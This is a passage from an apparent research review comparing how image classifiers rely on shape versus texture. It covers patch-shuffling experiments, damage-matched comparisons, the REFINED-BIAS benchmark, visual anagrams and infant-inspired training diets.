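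But a BagNet examines overlapping patches from all over the picture, not the pieces one by one. In the 3 by 3 grid, a little over 40% of all 33-pixel squares lie entirely within one piece. In the 6 by 6 grid, fewer than 3% do, so almost every patch contains a seam. A network that used only patches of this size could therefore also do much worse with the finer grid, because the seams would disrupt patches showing a sheep's ear as well as patches showing only wool. Running a BagNet on the same shuffled photographs would show how much of the 28% is due to seams. Doshi and colleagues included a BagNet as a check on patch borders in a different test of whole-object shape.

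This calculation shows that the drop from 83% to 28% is compatible with ResNet-50 relying on local shape, coarse texture or both, so it does not show that the network relies on texture. The shuffle breaks any pattern wider than 37 pixels, such as the patches on a giraffe or a wall of large bricks. The two measures of fine detail could not detect this damage because they measure the amount of fine variation in the picture, not whether a pattern continues from one piece to the next.

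Researchers also disagree about what shuffling removes. *The Shape of Events* (2026) treats patch shuffling as a test of global shape because the texture inside each patch survives. In its experiments, a network trained on stylised images lost accuracy in much the same way as an ordinary one when patches were shuffled. As Wen and colleagues also found, a higher shape bias did not bring more dependence on arrangement.

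In a further experiment, Burgert and colleagues removed two cues at once. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour. This agrees with their main result but has the same weakness, because the filter used to make the shape-only pictures was milder than the shuffle used to make the texture-only ones.

### Comparing changes that do equal damage

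Jiang and colleagues replied in July 2026 with a scale for the damage that each change does. They described every picture with hand-designed measurements of its patterns at several sizes, taken from 21 overlapping regions. They then calculated how well these measurements separate the 16 categories:

J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories)

The Semantic Degradation Index, or SDI, is the share of this separation that a change destroys:

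SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original

If J is 3 for the original photographs and 2.4 after blurring, the SDI is 0.2. Another distortion that lowers J to 2.4 counts as equally damaging, and the researchers can then compare how much accuracy a network loses under each.

Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to reduce texture. To disrupt shape, they warped the image along a grid, which avoids the seams that shuffling patches creates. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs, including ResNet-50, lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. They concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of the 2025 result.

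How the blurring and bending settings are matched seems to matter. At one pair of settings that the team picked as representative, EfficientNet kept 75% of its accuracy after blurring and 73% after bending, so it seemed to rely slightly more on shape. Even at these settings, the other four CNNs kept less accuracy after blurring than after bending. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% after blurring and 72% after bending.

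The study replaced the operation that produced the 28% figure, so it does not overturn that figure. Bending distorts contours but leaves neighbouring parts next to each other, so a network may still recognise a crooked ear. Blur also damages contours. At the representative setting, it lowered one of the two measures of edge structure to 57% of its original value, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may come from local shape.

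The damage scale has a weakness too. Jiang and colleagues fitted their description of the categories, which had up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 or so photographs they used to calculate J_original. With so many dimensions and so few photographs, the categories look well separated partly by chance, and even a harmless change to the photographs can reduce the separation. This effect may differ between blurring and bending. The team acknowledges that its conclusion depends on the two operations, the models and the measurements it chose.

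### Medical and satellite images

Conflict images require objects with a recognisable outline, so researchers cannot easily make them from tissue samples or aerial views of farmland. Removing one cue at a time works on any kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images. The datasets have different numbers of classes, so the team rescaled accuracy to make them comparable:

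rescaled accuracy = (accuracy after the change − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

With ten equally common classes, guessing is right 10% of the time. A network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% therefore has a rescaled accuracy of (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.5.

On everyday photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy the most, while smoothing and greyscale had little effect. Medical classifiers depended more on colour, and lost much of their accuracy on grey pictures in most of the datasets, including stained tissue, blood cells and skin. Chest X-rays were the exception because they are already grey. Smoothing moderately reduced accuracy on images of tissue and blood cells but had little effect on images of skin and retinas.

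Satellite classifiers relied on texture more than the other two groups. Smoothing substantially lowered their accuracy on all five datasets, and removing colour also lowered it. A field or a residential area has no fixed outline, and its surface pattern often defines the class.

All the classifiers used the same network design, so these differences must come from the images and the training. In the main comparison, only the everyday classifiers started from ImageNet weights. That does not explain the result, because everyday classifiers trained from scratch depended on local shape even more. But Jiang and colleagues' objection still applies across domains. A filter of the same strength may remove more useful information from an aerial view, where houses and trees are only a few pixels wide, than from a close-up of a dog.

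### REFINED-BIAS

In March 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed a third approach. They still compared shape with texture but made new images and a new score, which they call REFINED-BIAS. Their first objection to the 2018 images is that many are ambiguous. A keyboard with elephant skin, for example, has so much texture that its shape is unrecognisable.

Twenty-two people were asked to name both the shape and the texture in the conflict images. They named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures, and they agreed less about the textures. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answers and 0 if they agree no more than by chance, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. These figures support the suspicion that people find the 2018 textures hard to recognise, and that this partly explains the human shape bias of 96%.

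Another objection is that limiting the allowed answers can change which answer is recorded. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" as the most probable label for a picture and "cat" as the second. If the researchers accept only 16 categories and "rabbit" isn't one of them, they record "cat" instead. When Kim and colleagues allowed all labels, CNNs trained on ImageNet named the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. However, the restriction raised the shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-50 by only three or four points, to 22%.

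The new dataset has 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. For a shape image, software isolates the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

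The new score uses the rank of the correct label among all the network's labels. First place earns 1, second place 1/2, and hundredth place 1/100. The average score over all shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over all texture images is its texture sensitivity. If the correct labels for three shape images rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53. If the correct labels for three texture images rank 1st, 1st and 4th, texture sensitivity is 0.75. Kim and colleagues define texture preference as texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, which here is 0.75 / 1.28 = 0.58.

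Measuring sensitivity to each cue separately shows how well a network recognises that cue, which a ratio such as shape bias does not show. The table compares these sensitivities with shape bias on the 2018 images, scored with the restricted list.

| Network | Shape bias, 2018 images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary and stylised images | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
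| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| BagNet-33 | 6% | 0.24 | 0.80 |

The modern recipe left shape bias almost unchanged but greatly improved the network's ability to recognise shapes. Strong adversarial training more than tripled shape bias, but made the network worse at recognising both shapes and textures. As the researchers reduced the numerical precision of ordinary ResNets' weights, shape bias also rose, while the networks became worse at recognising shapes and textures and their ordinary accuracy fell.

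Across 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those with higher shape sensitivity tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, and so did those with higher texture sensitivity. This suggests that accurate classifiers use both cues, which agrees with Li and colleagues' results from training on both shape and texture labels.

For the ordinary ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49 (0.50 when calculated from the sensitivities they list), compared with 0.77 on the 2018 images. They take the lower figure as support for Burgert and colleagues, but the two figures measure different things. In REFINED-BIAS, shape and texture appear in separate images and never conflict, so its "preference" compares how well a network recognises each. A network could recognise both equally well and still follow texture every time the two conflicted.

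The figure also depends on the choice of classes. For example, an hourglass is easy to recognise by its outline and a strawberry by its surface. When the team used classes without such a distinctive cue, training designed to encourage shape no longer had a significant effect on the preference score.

Kim and colleagues defend their test mainly by showing that it gives the results they expected. In their test, shape preference rose with four kinds of training that should encourage it and did not change significantly with adversarial training. Burgert's and Tartaglini's tests did not show this pattern. But adversarial training smooths a network's filters and could therefore make fine texture less useful, so a test that detects a change in cue use after adversarial training is not necessarily wrong.

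### Squares and circles

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, criticised conflict images for putting texture in the background and suppression for leaving some of the unwanted cue behind. Kayyam, who works at the chip company BrainChip, instead trained small networks from scratch on artificial 28-by-28-pixel images. Squares always contained a striped grating and circles always contained dots, so a network could use either cue. The shapes varied in size and position on a plain background.

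The experiment used 5,000 training pictures and 2,000 test pictures. After training, each network was tested on four kinds of picture: pictures like those in training, pictures with the textures swapped, texture alone and shape alone. In the texture-only test, the pattern filled the whole picture so that no outline revealed the object.

The networks were almost perfect on pictures like those in training, but when Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy collapsed because the networks followed the texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam takes this agreement between the conflict test and the suppression test as evidence that the preference for texture is real and not produced by one method. In the abstract of the accompanying paper, *Position*, Kayyam adds that evidence for shape bias typically reflects the use of local fragments rather than an object's overall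 structure.

The experiment is well controlled, but its images are very unlike photographs. At 28 pixels, a small filter can detect a stripe directly, while a small square and a small circle differ mainly in a few pixels at the corners. Texture may have dominated because these textures were easy to detect and these shapes were hard to tell apart. Experiments with other artificial images have found the opposite. For example, CNNs learned mainly shape in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments.

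Kayyam's stronger claim is that CNN architecture causes the preference. Kayyam argues that local filters favour fine detail and pooling discards the positions of parts, so more data or altered training images will not solve the problem. Kayyam's own comparison weakens this explanation, because texture alone also worked better than shape alone for a vision transformer and for a fully connected network, which has no local filters or pooling. Kayyam says any reliance on texture in the fully connected network must come from the data.

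One design change, keeping most of a CNN's units inactive, did improve its performance on shape alone and on pictures with swapped textures. The improvement did not carry over to textured versions of handwritten digits or pictures of clothes, so Kayyam regards it only as a sign that design can make a difference.

Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence that a network's design affects which cues it uses. Across 14 CNNs, receptive field width had a rank correlation of 0.94 with shape sensitivity, and networks with narrower fields were more sensitive to texture. The three BagNets had the narrowest fields and the lowest shape sensitivity. But the wider networks also tended to be deeper and more accurate, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of receptive field width. Training also has large effects when the design is fixed, as the two ResNet-50s in Burgert and colleagues' experiment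 show.

Kayyam replies that special training changes a network's behavior but not the underlying mechanism, so the preference returns when the images change. That difference would matter, but the experiment with squares and circles does not test it, because Kayyam trained those networks without altered images and did not compare their preferences before and after a distribution shift.

### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

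The ordinary ResNet-50 appears in most of these studies, which makes it easier to see where they conflict.

| Study | Result for an ordinary ResNet-50 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Shape bias of 22% | Preference, with texture in the background |
| Tartaglini and colleagues | Shape bias slightly above 50% | Preference, with a white background |
| Wen and colleagues | 69% correct, against 86% for people | Sensitivity to arrangement |
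| Burgert and colleagues | Keeps 28% without local shape, 80% without texture | Reliance |
| Jiang and colleagues | Loses more from blurring than from bending | Reliance, at matched damage |
| Kim and colleagues | Sensitivity of 0.56 to shape and 0.57 to texture | Competence |

A network can follow texture when the cues conflict, lose more accuracy when a shuffle breaks up local shape, and recognise pure shapes and pure textures about equally well. The results of Geirhos, Burgert, Kim and their colleagues could therefore all be correct for the same ResNet-50. But Burgert and colleagues' results on reliance do not establish the claim about preference in their title, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They draw the distinction themselves, noting that a model may follow a cue in a conflict because it stands out, not because it is more useful.

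Kayyam also agrees with Burgert and colleagues on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both think CNNs rely heavily on small parts of an image. Burgert and colleagues call much of this local shape and count it as evidence against texture bias, while Kayyam treats it as a failure to use global shape. Whether a curl of wool is a texture or a small contour depends on how the terms are defined, but experiments can test how wide an area a network needs to recognise a sheep and whether misplaced legs affect its classification.

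Two other factual disagreements remain. The first is over whether CNNs rely more on shape or on texture in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues reach opposite conclusions, but they used different operations to remove the two cues. Comparing how much damage these operations do would require testing the same networks on the same pictures with shuffling, bending, blurring and edge-preserving filters. The second is over how much of the preference for texture comes from the architecture. Hermann and colleagues made a standard ResNet-50 prefer shape just by altering its training images, which is evidence against Kayyam's claim that training cannot change the preference, at least as measured by the network's answers.

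## 2025 to 2026: tests and training for whole-object shape

A network that names the shape in a conflict image may be responding only to a local part, such as an ear or a hoof. In 2025, Doshi and colleagues built a test in which recognising local parts should not be enough. The two pictures in each pair contain the same 16 pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised both animals in 17% of the pairs, and a transformer trained on captioned images did so in 78%. Other researchers have tried to make networks use shape more by changing their training. Starting with blurred, low-contrast images like those an infant sees raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to as much as 90%.

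### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues call these pairs visual anagrams. To make one, a diffusion model gradually turns random noise into a picture that fits two written prompts. At each step, the model predicts which noise to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf. The software then rearranges the picture's 16 squares into a second layout, and the model does the same to make that version look like an elephant. The software puts the second prediction back into the original order, combines it with the first and removes the noise. Both prompts ask for a painting in plain black paint on a grey background, so the surface doesn't reveal the animal.

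The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. A model passes a pair only if it names both animals correctly, and its configural shape score is the share of pairs it passes. Random guessing would pass one pair in 81 (1/9 × 1/9). A model that ignores the arrangement gives the same answer to both pictures of a pair, so it could get half of all the pictures right and still score zero. Unlike shape bias, the score does not go up just because a model gets worse at texture.

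A model might still find clues along the seams, because rearranging the squares changes which edges meet. BagNets are a useful check because they can detect details at a seam but cannot relate distant parts of the picture. The three BagNets passed only one, two and four of the 72 pairs. The test also crops each picture from 256 to 224 pixels, which removes about 23% of its area, so the two pictures in a pair no longer contain exactly the same pixels. The BagNets' failure makes this flaw seem minor too.

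### The scores of 86 models

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The table gives some of their results.

| Model | Main training | ImageNet top-1 | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | not given | 16.7% |
| Transformer (ViT-B/16) | ImageNet labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| Transformer (DINOv2-B/14) | Images without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
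| Transformer (SigLIP ViT-B/16) | Images with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

The transformer trained on ImageNet labels and SigLIP have similar designs and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP passed 56 of the 72 pairs and the other model passed only 17. The highest-scoring models did almost as well as people who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. With so few pairs, each one changes a model's score by 1.4 percentage points, but the scores correlated at 0.99 with those on a set of 1,440 pairs.

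Some of SigLIP's lead may come from familiarity with paintings, which are much more common among captioned web images than in ImageNet. Doshi and colleagues reply that the painted surface is not the main problem, because even low-scoring models can recognise single anagram pictures. That only partly answers the objection. A model must recognise both pictures to pass a pair, so the score magnifies any general difficulty with the pictures. A model that recognised each picture half the time, independently of the other, would pass only a quarter of the pairs.

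Training on stylised images greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. The same was true of adversarial training, and of networks in which each layer passes on only the outputs of its most active units. These methods evidently make networks rely less on texture without teaching them much about how parts fit together, which agrees with Wen and colleagues' odd-one-out results.

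Across all 86 models, the configural shape score and shape bias had a correlation of 0.64. Doshi and colleagues used a stricter version of shape bias for this:

corrected shape bias = √(shape bias × share of all images named by shape)

Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. Its ordinary shape bias is 80%, but its corrected score is 25%.

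Models with high configural shape scores were also more robust to noise (a correlation of 0.81) and relied less on the background (0.76). The corrected shape bias predicted both less well, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.32. But many of the top models were also trained on far more images, which could have improved all of these results.

### Distant patches and the middle layers

In a transformer, patches affect each other only through self-attention, so researchers can block certain connections and measure what is lost. Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2, which divides a picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. In one layer at a time, they let each patch exchange information only with patches at most one or two steps away, or only with patches further away. The class token kept all its connections.

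Allowing only nearby connections in the middle layers sharply lowered DINOv2's score, but doing so in early or late layers had much less effect. Allowing only distant connections changed the score little in any layer. Doshi and colleagues concluded that DINOv2 combines distant parts of the object mainly in its middle layers. The transformer trained on ImageNet labels, which had a low score to begin with, was less affected.

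Allowing only nearby connections blocks far more of them than allowing only distant ones. A patch away from the border has 13 patches within two steps, counting itself, so the first restriction blocks its connections to the other 243 patches, while the second blocks its connections to those 13. A fairer comparison would block 243 patches at random. The imbalance does not weaken the finding about the middle layers, because the researchers blocked the same number of connections in every layer.

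They also compared the models' internal values for different pairs of pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another transformer trained with captions, the values for a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces were more similar than those for two wolves made of different pieces. In the last layers, the values for the two wolves were more similar. In every layer of ResNet-50, pictures made of the same pieces had more similar values than pictures of the same animal made of different pieces.

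In a follow-up paper, *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) separated information about where a patch is from information about what it contains. High-scoring models kept the position information intact into deeper layers, while information from distant patches changed how the models represented each patch's contents. This would let a model treat the same black curve as part of a trunk in one layout and part of a tail in another.

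### Training on an infant's view

Infants begin with blurred vision, weak colour and poor sensitivity to contrast. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether a network that starts with similar images learns to use shape more. From measurements of people's vision between birth and the age of 25, they worked out how to alter the training images for each month of life:

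- **Blur:** The blur matches the sharpness of vision at that age. On an image 224 pixels wide, its standard deviation is about 9 pixels for 20/600 vision (detail that a person with normal sight could see from 600 feet has to be 20 feet away) and 0.3 pixels for normal vision.
- **Colour:** The image is a mixture of its grey and colour versions, with more colour as age increases.
- **Contrast:** The software splits the image into patterns of different fineness and deletes those whose power is below a threshold.

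The contrast threshold at an age of t months is

T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(⌊t/λ⌋, 1)

P is the power of the strongest pattern in the image, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. β controls how high the threshold starts, and λ controls how fast it falls. If β = 0.0001 and C = 0.5, then at ages below λ months the software deletes every pattern with less than 0.00005 times the strongest pattern's power.

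Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s for 300 passes through ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. They chose one version for accuracy (DVD-P), one for shape bias (DVD-S) and one as a compromise (DVD-B). Each pass represents four months of life for DVD-P, one month for DVD-S and two months for DVD-B, so the models reach adult vision at different points in training. The models also have different contrast settings.

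| Training | Passes until adult vision | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 34% | 63.0% |
| DVD-P | 75 | 70% | 65.0% |
| DVD-B | 150 | 83% | 58.7% |
| DVD-S | 300 | 90% | given only in a graph |

DVD-P doubled shape bias and gained 2 points of accuracy, so a much stronger preference for shape need not make a network less accurate. DVD-B, which had a still stronger shape bias, lost 4.3 points. Jaini and colleagues reported a shape bias of 99% for Imagen in 2023, although Lu and colleagues call their own result the strongest reliance on shape reported so far. The scores are not calculated in quite the same way, since Lu and colleagues generally use the median of the 16 categories.

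The increase also appeared with two other training collections and eight more network designs, including two transformers. Most of these figures, including those in the table, come from a single trained network per condition. The team trained three networks per condition to measure how shape bias developed over time, to run the test of image order described below, and to make the main comparisons on damaged images.

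DVD-B also lost less accuracy than the ordinary network on damaged images. At the highest severity of noise, blur or bad weather, it was about twice as accurate. Under one adversarial attack it scored 39%, compared with 11% for the ordinary network, but the attack was very weak. It changed pixels by at most a quarter of one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Training on blurred and filtered pictures is also a form of data augmentation, so the gains may not come from using shape.

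### Order and contrast

Lu and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from the order of training or just from seeing degraded images. They trained other networks on the same levels of blur, colour and contrast in random order. These networks named the shape less often and the texture more often than those trained in the normal order, so the order seems to matter.

The team then tested every combination of the three changes. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, blur alone 41%, and blur with colour 44%. All three together gave 85%. Each result comes from one network, so the difference between 41% and 44% may be chance, but the difference between 41% and 73% is harder to attribute to chance. Lu and colleagues concluded that contrast, which earlier studies of infant vision in networks had neglected, is the main cause of shape bias.

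But their contrast step also removes fine detail. In ImageNet photographs, power falls with frequency at an exponent of 2.46, according to *The Shape of Events*, so a pattern ten times as fine has about 1/290 of the power. A threshold on power therefore removes much of the fine texture, as blur does. Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than sharpness, so the contrast step affects more of the training. Blur might also have had a larger effect if it had lasted as long.

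Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, tried a similar approach without the contrast step. They trained networks without labels on videos from a camera on a child's head. They blurred the frames and weakened their colour for the first 30% of training, and throughout training they taught the networks to give similar outputs for neighbouring frames.

Shape bias was higher than with ordinary training, rising from 19.8% to 29.1% in one transformer, but only from 19.1% to 19.2% in another and by 4 to 5 points in two ResNets. On silhouettes, one transformer gained 11 points and one ResNet lost 13. These tests used only three object classes, with 30 silhouettes in all, so they are weak evidence for the strong shape bias that Cai and colleagues claim. The small gains fit Lu and colleagues' finding that blur and colour have little effect without contrast, but the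 two studies also used different training images, objectives and shape bias formulas.

The evidence on damaged images is better. Three of the four networks made clearly fewer errors on damaged ImageNet photographs, and the fourth did about as well as before. Image order mattered again in separate experiments on videos of single objects, where a network trained on images that progressed from grey to colour had a corruption error of 84.8%, compared with 87.3% for random order and 94.1% for the reverse order.

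### Shapes hidden in scenes

Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench, a set of pictures in which the elements of a scene form a hidden object. The houses of a medieval village might form the shape of a cat. The set has 6,874 pictures showing 16 shapes in 11 kinds of scene. Shape recall is the share of pictures in which the model identifies the hidden shape, and scene recall is the share in which it identifies the scene.

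| Model | Shape recall |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 8.71% |
| ResNet-50, stylised images | 14.32% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 15.45% |
| DVD-P | 16.43% |
| Transformer (ViT-L) | 17.13% |
| DVD-S | 36.21% |

DVD-S identified the hidden shape four times as often as the ordinary ResNet-50, though it still missed almost two thirds of the shapes. It identified the scene in only 20% of the pictures, compared with about 60% for most other models. This is better evidence that a model uses large-scale shape than a score on conflict images, because the pieces that form the cat are houses, not ears and paws. But DVD-S might do well simply because it ignores the fine detail that makes up the scene. Blur alone greatly raised OpenCLIP's shape bias in Wolff and colleagues' experiment, so testing ordinary networks on blurred versions of these pictures would show how much of DVD-S's advantage comes from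 ignoring detail.

DVD-S also beat three general-purpose models, GPT-4o (15.17%), Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.24%) and Llama 4 Scout (12.47%). Lu and colleagues say they told these models to look for the shape, but the prompt in their methods is only to choose the best of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. A model that detected both the village and the cat could reasonably have answered with the village. All three models are also old by now. *GestaltBench* (2026) is a newer test of this kind for vision-language models, with pictures such as animals drawn in text symbols or in a few black-and-white fragments.

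### Learning from an event camera

An event camera records only changes in brightness, so it responds to edges and hardly at all to plain surfaces. *The Shape of Events* used a network trained on such recordings as a teacher for an ordinary CNN. The recordings came from an existing dataset made by filming ImageNet pictures on a monitor. The student network, a ResNet-34, received the original photographs and was trained by distillation, learning to match both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities.

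Shape bias rose from 21.2% to 37.5%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. A student that learned only from the teacher's probabilities reached a shape bias of 48.7%, but its accuracy dropped to 53.5%, partly because the teacher was right only 48.4% of the time. A teacher trained on edge drawings instead gave a shape bias of only 27.0%, so edge detection alone does not explain the effect of the recordings. Training on ordinary and stylised photographs together gave a shape bias of 42.8% and an accuracy of 72.2%, both higher than in the first result.

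When the researchers cut pictures into squares and shuffled them, the event-trained student lost more accuracy than an ordinary network, whereas the network trained on stylised images did not. With a modern training recipe, the student kept 53% of its accuracy after a 4 by 4 shuffle, and the ordinary network kept 71%. The researchers take this as evidence that the student depends on large-scale shape. But shuffling also adds false edges, which should especially harm a network that learned from edges. Visual anagrams would be a better test because the diffusion model makes the pieces fit together in both layouts.

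### Shading and three-dimensional form

Most of these tests treat shape as two-dimensional. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) used computer models of objects to make 120,000 images from many viewpoints. Each object had the texture of something else, and they made versions with and without shading and the shadows that an object casts on itself.

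People were much better than every network at naming the shape, but the gap was smaller when the images had shading. Tests that show only an outline may therefore understate how well networks use shape in ordinary photographs.

Shading helped people most with objects seen from unusual angles, but it helped networks most with typical views. Baker and colleagues argue that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks use it as another surface cue, like texture. A simpler explanation is that shading may help networks mainly by making the test images more like their training photographs, which mostly show shaded objects from typical angles.

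### Architecture or training

Kayyam blames the design of CNNs for their poor use of whole-object shape. Design can prevent a network from using it, as BagNets cannot relate distant parts of an image and so cannot solve the anagrams. But an ordinary CNN can relate distant parts, and replacing it with a transformer helped only a little when both learned from ImageNet labels. The ResNet-50 passed 17% of the pairs and the transformer 24%. The difference was much larger between two transformers of similar design but different training, which passed 24% and 78%.

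The way a transformer encodes patch positions may matter more. Five versions replace or supplement the standard position embeddings with information about patches' relative positions. After training on labels, they passed between 39% and 53% of the pairs. This isolates the effect of the design only if their training was otherwise the same as the standard transformer's.

Doshi and colleagues think the training objective matters most. DINOv2, for instance, trains one copy of the network on small crops to match the output of another copy that receives larger crops, which may encourage it to relate parts to the whole. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from comparing already trained models that also differ in their training images. The results also don't show that a CNN could do as well with the right training, because the 86 models include no CNN trained to match images with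 captions.

In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Both a transformer and a CNN trained this way separated objects from their backgrounds in their internal values without being taught to. Further training on class labels made such networks less sensitive to the arrangement of parts, as measured by the odd-one-out test. Training on labels may therefore discourage networks from using whole-object shape, perhaps because a few local parts are usually enough to get the label right.

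The two teams disagree about two training methods. Doshi and colleagues consider filling in hidden parts insufficient for a high anagram score, but Li and colleagues found that it gave high scores on their own odd-one-out test. Li and colleagues also restored some sensitivity to arrangement by keeping only the most active units, a method that did not raise anagram scores. A network could do well on the odd-one-out test and still fail the anagrams, because the odd-one-out test only requires it to notice that a picture's arrangement differs, while the anagrams require it to name the object from that arrangement.
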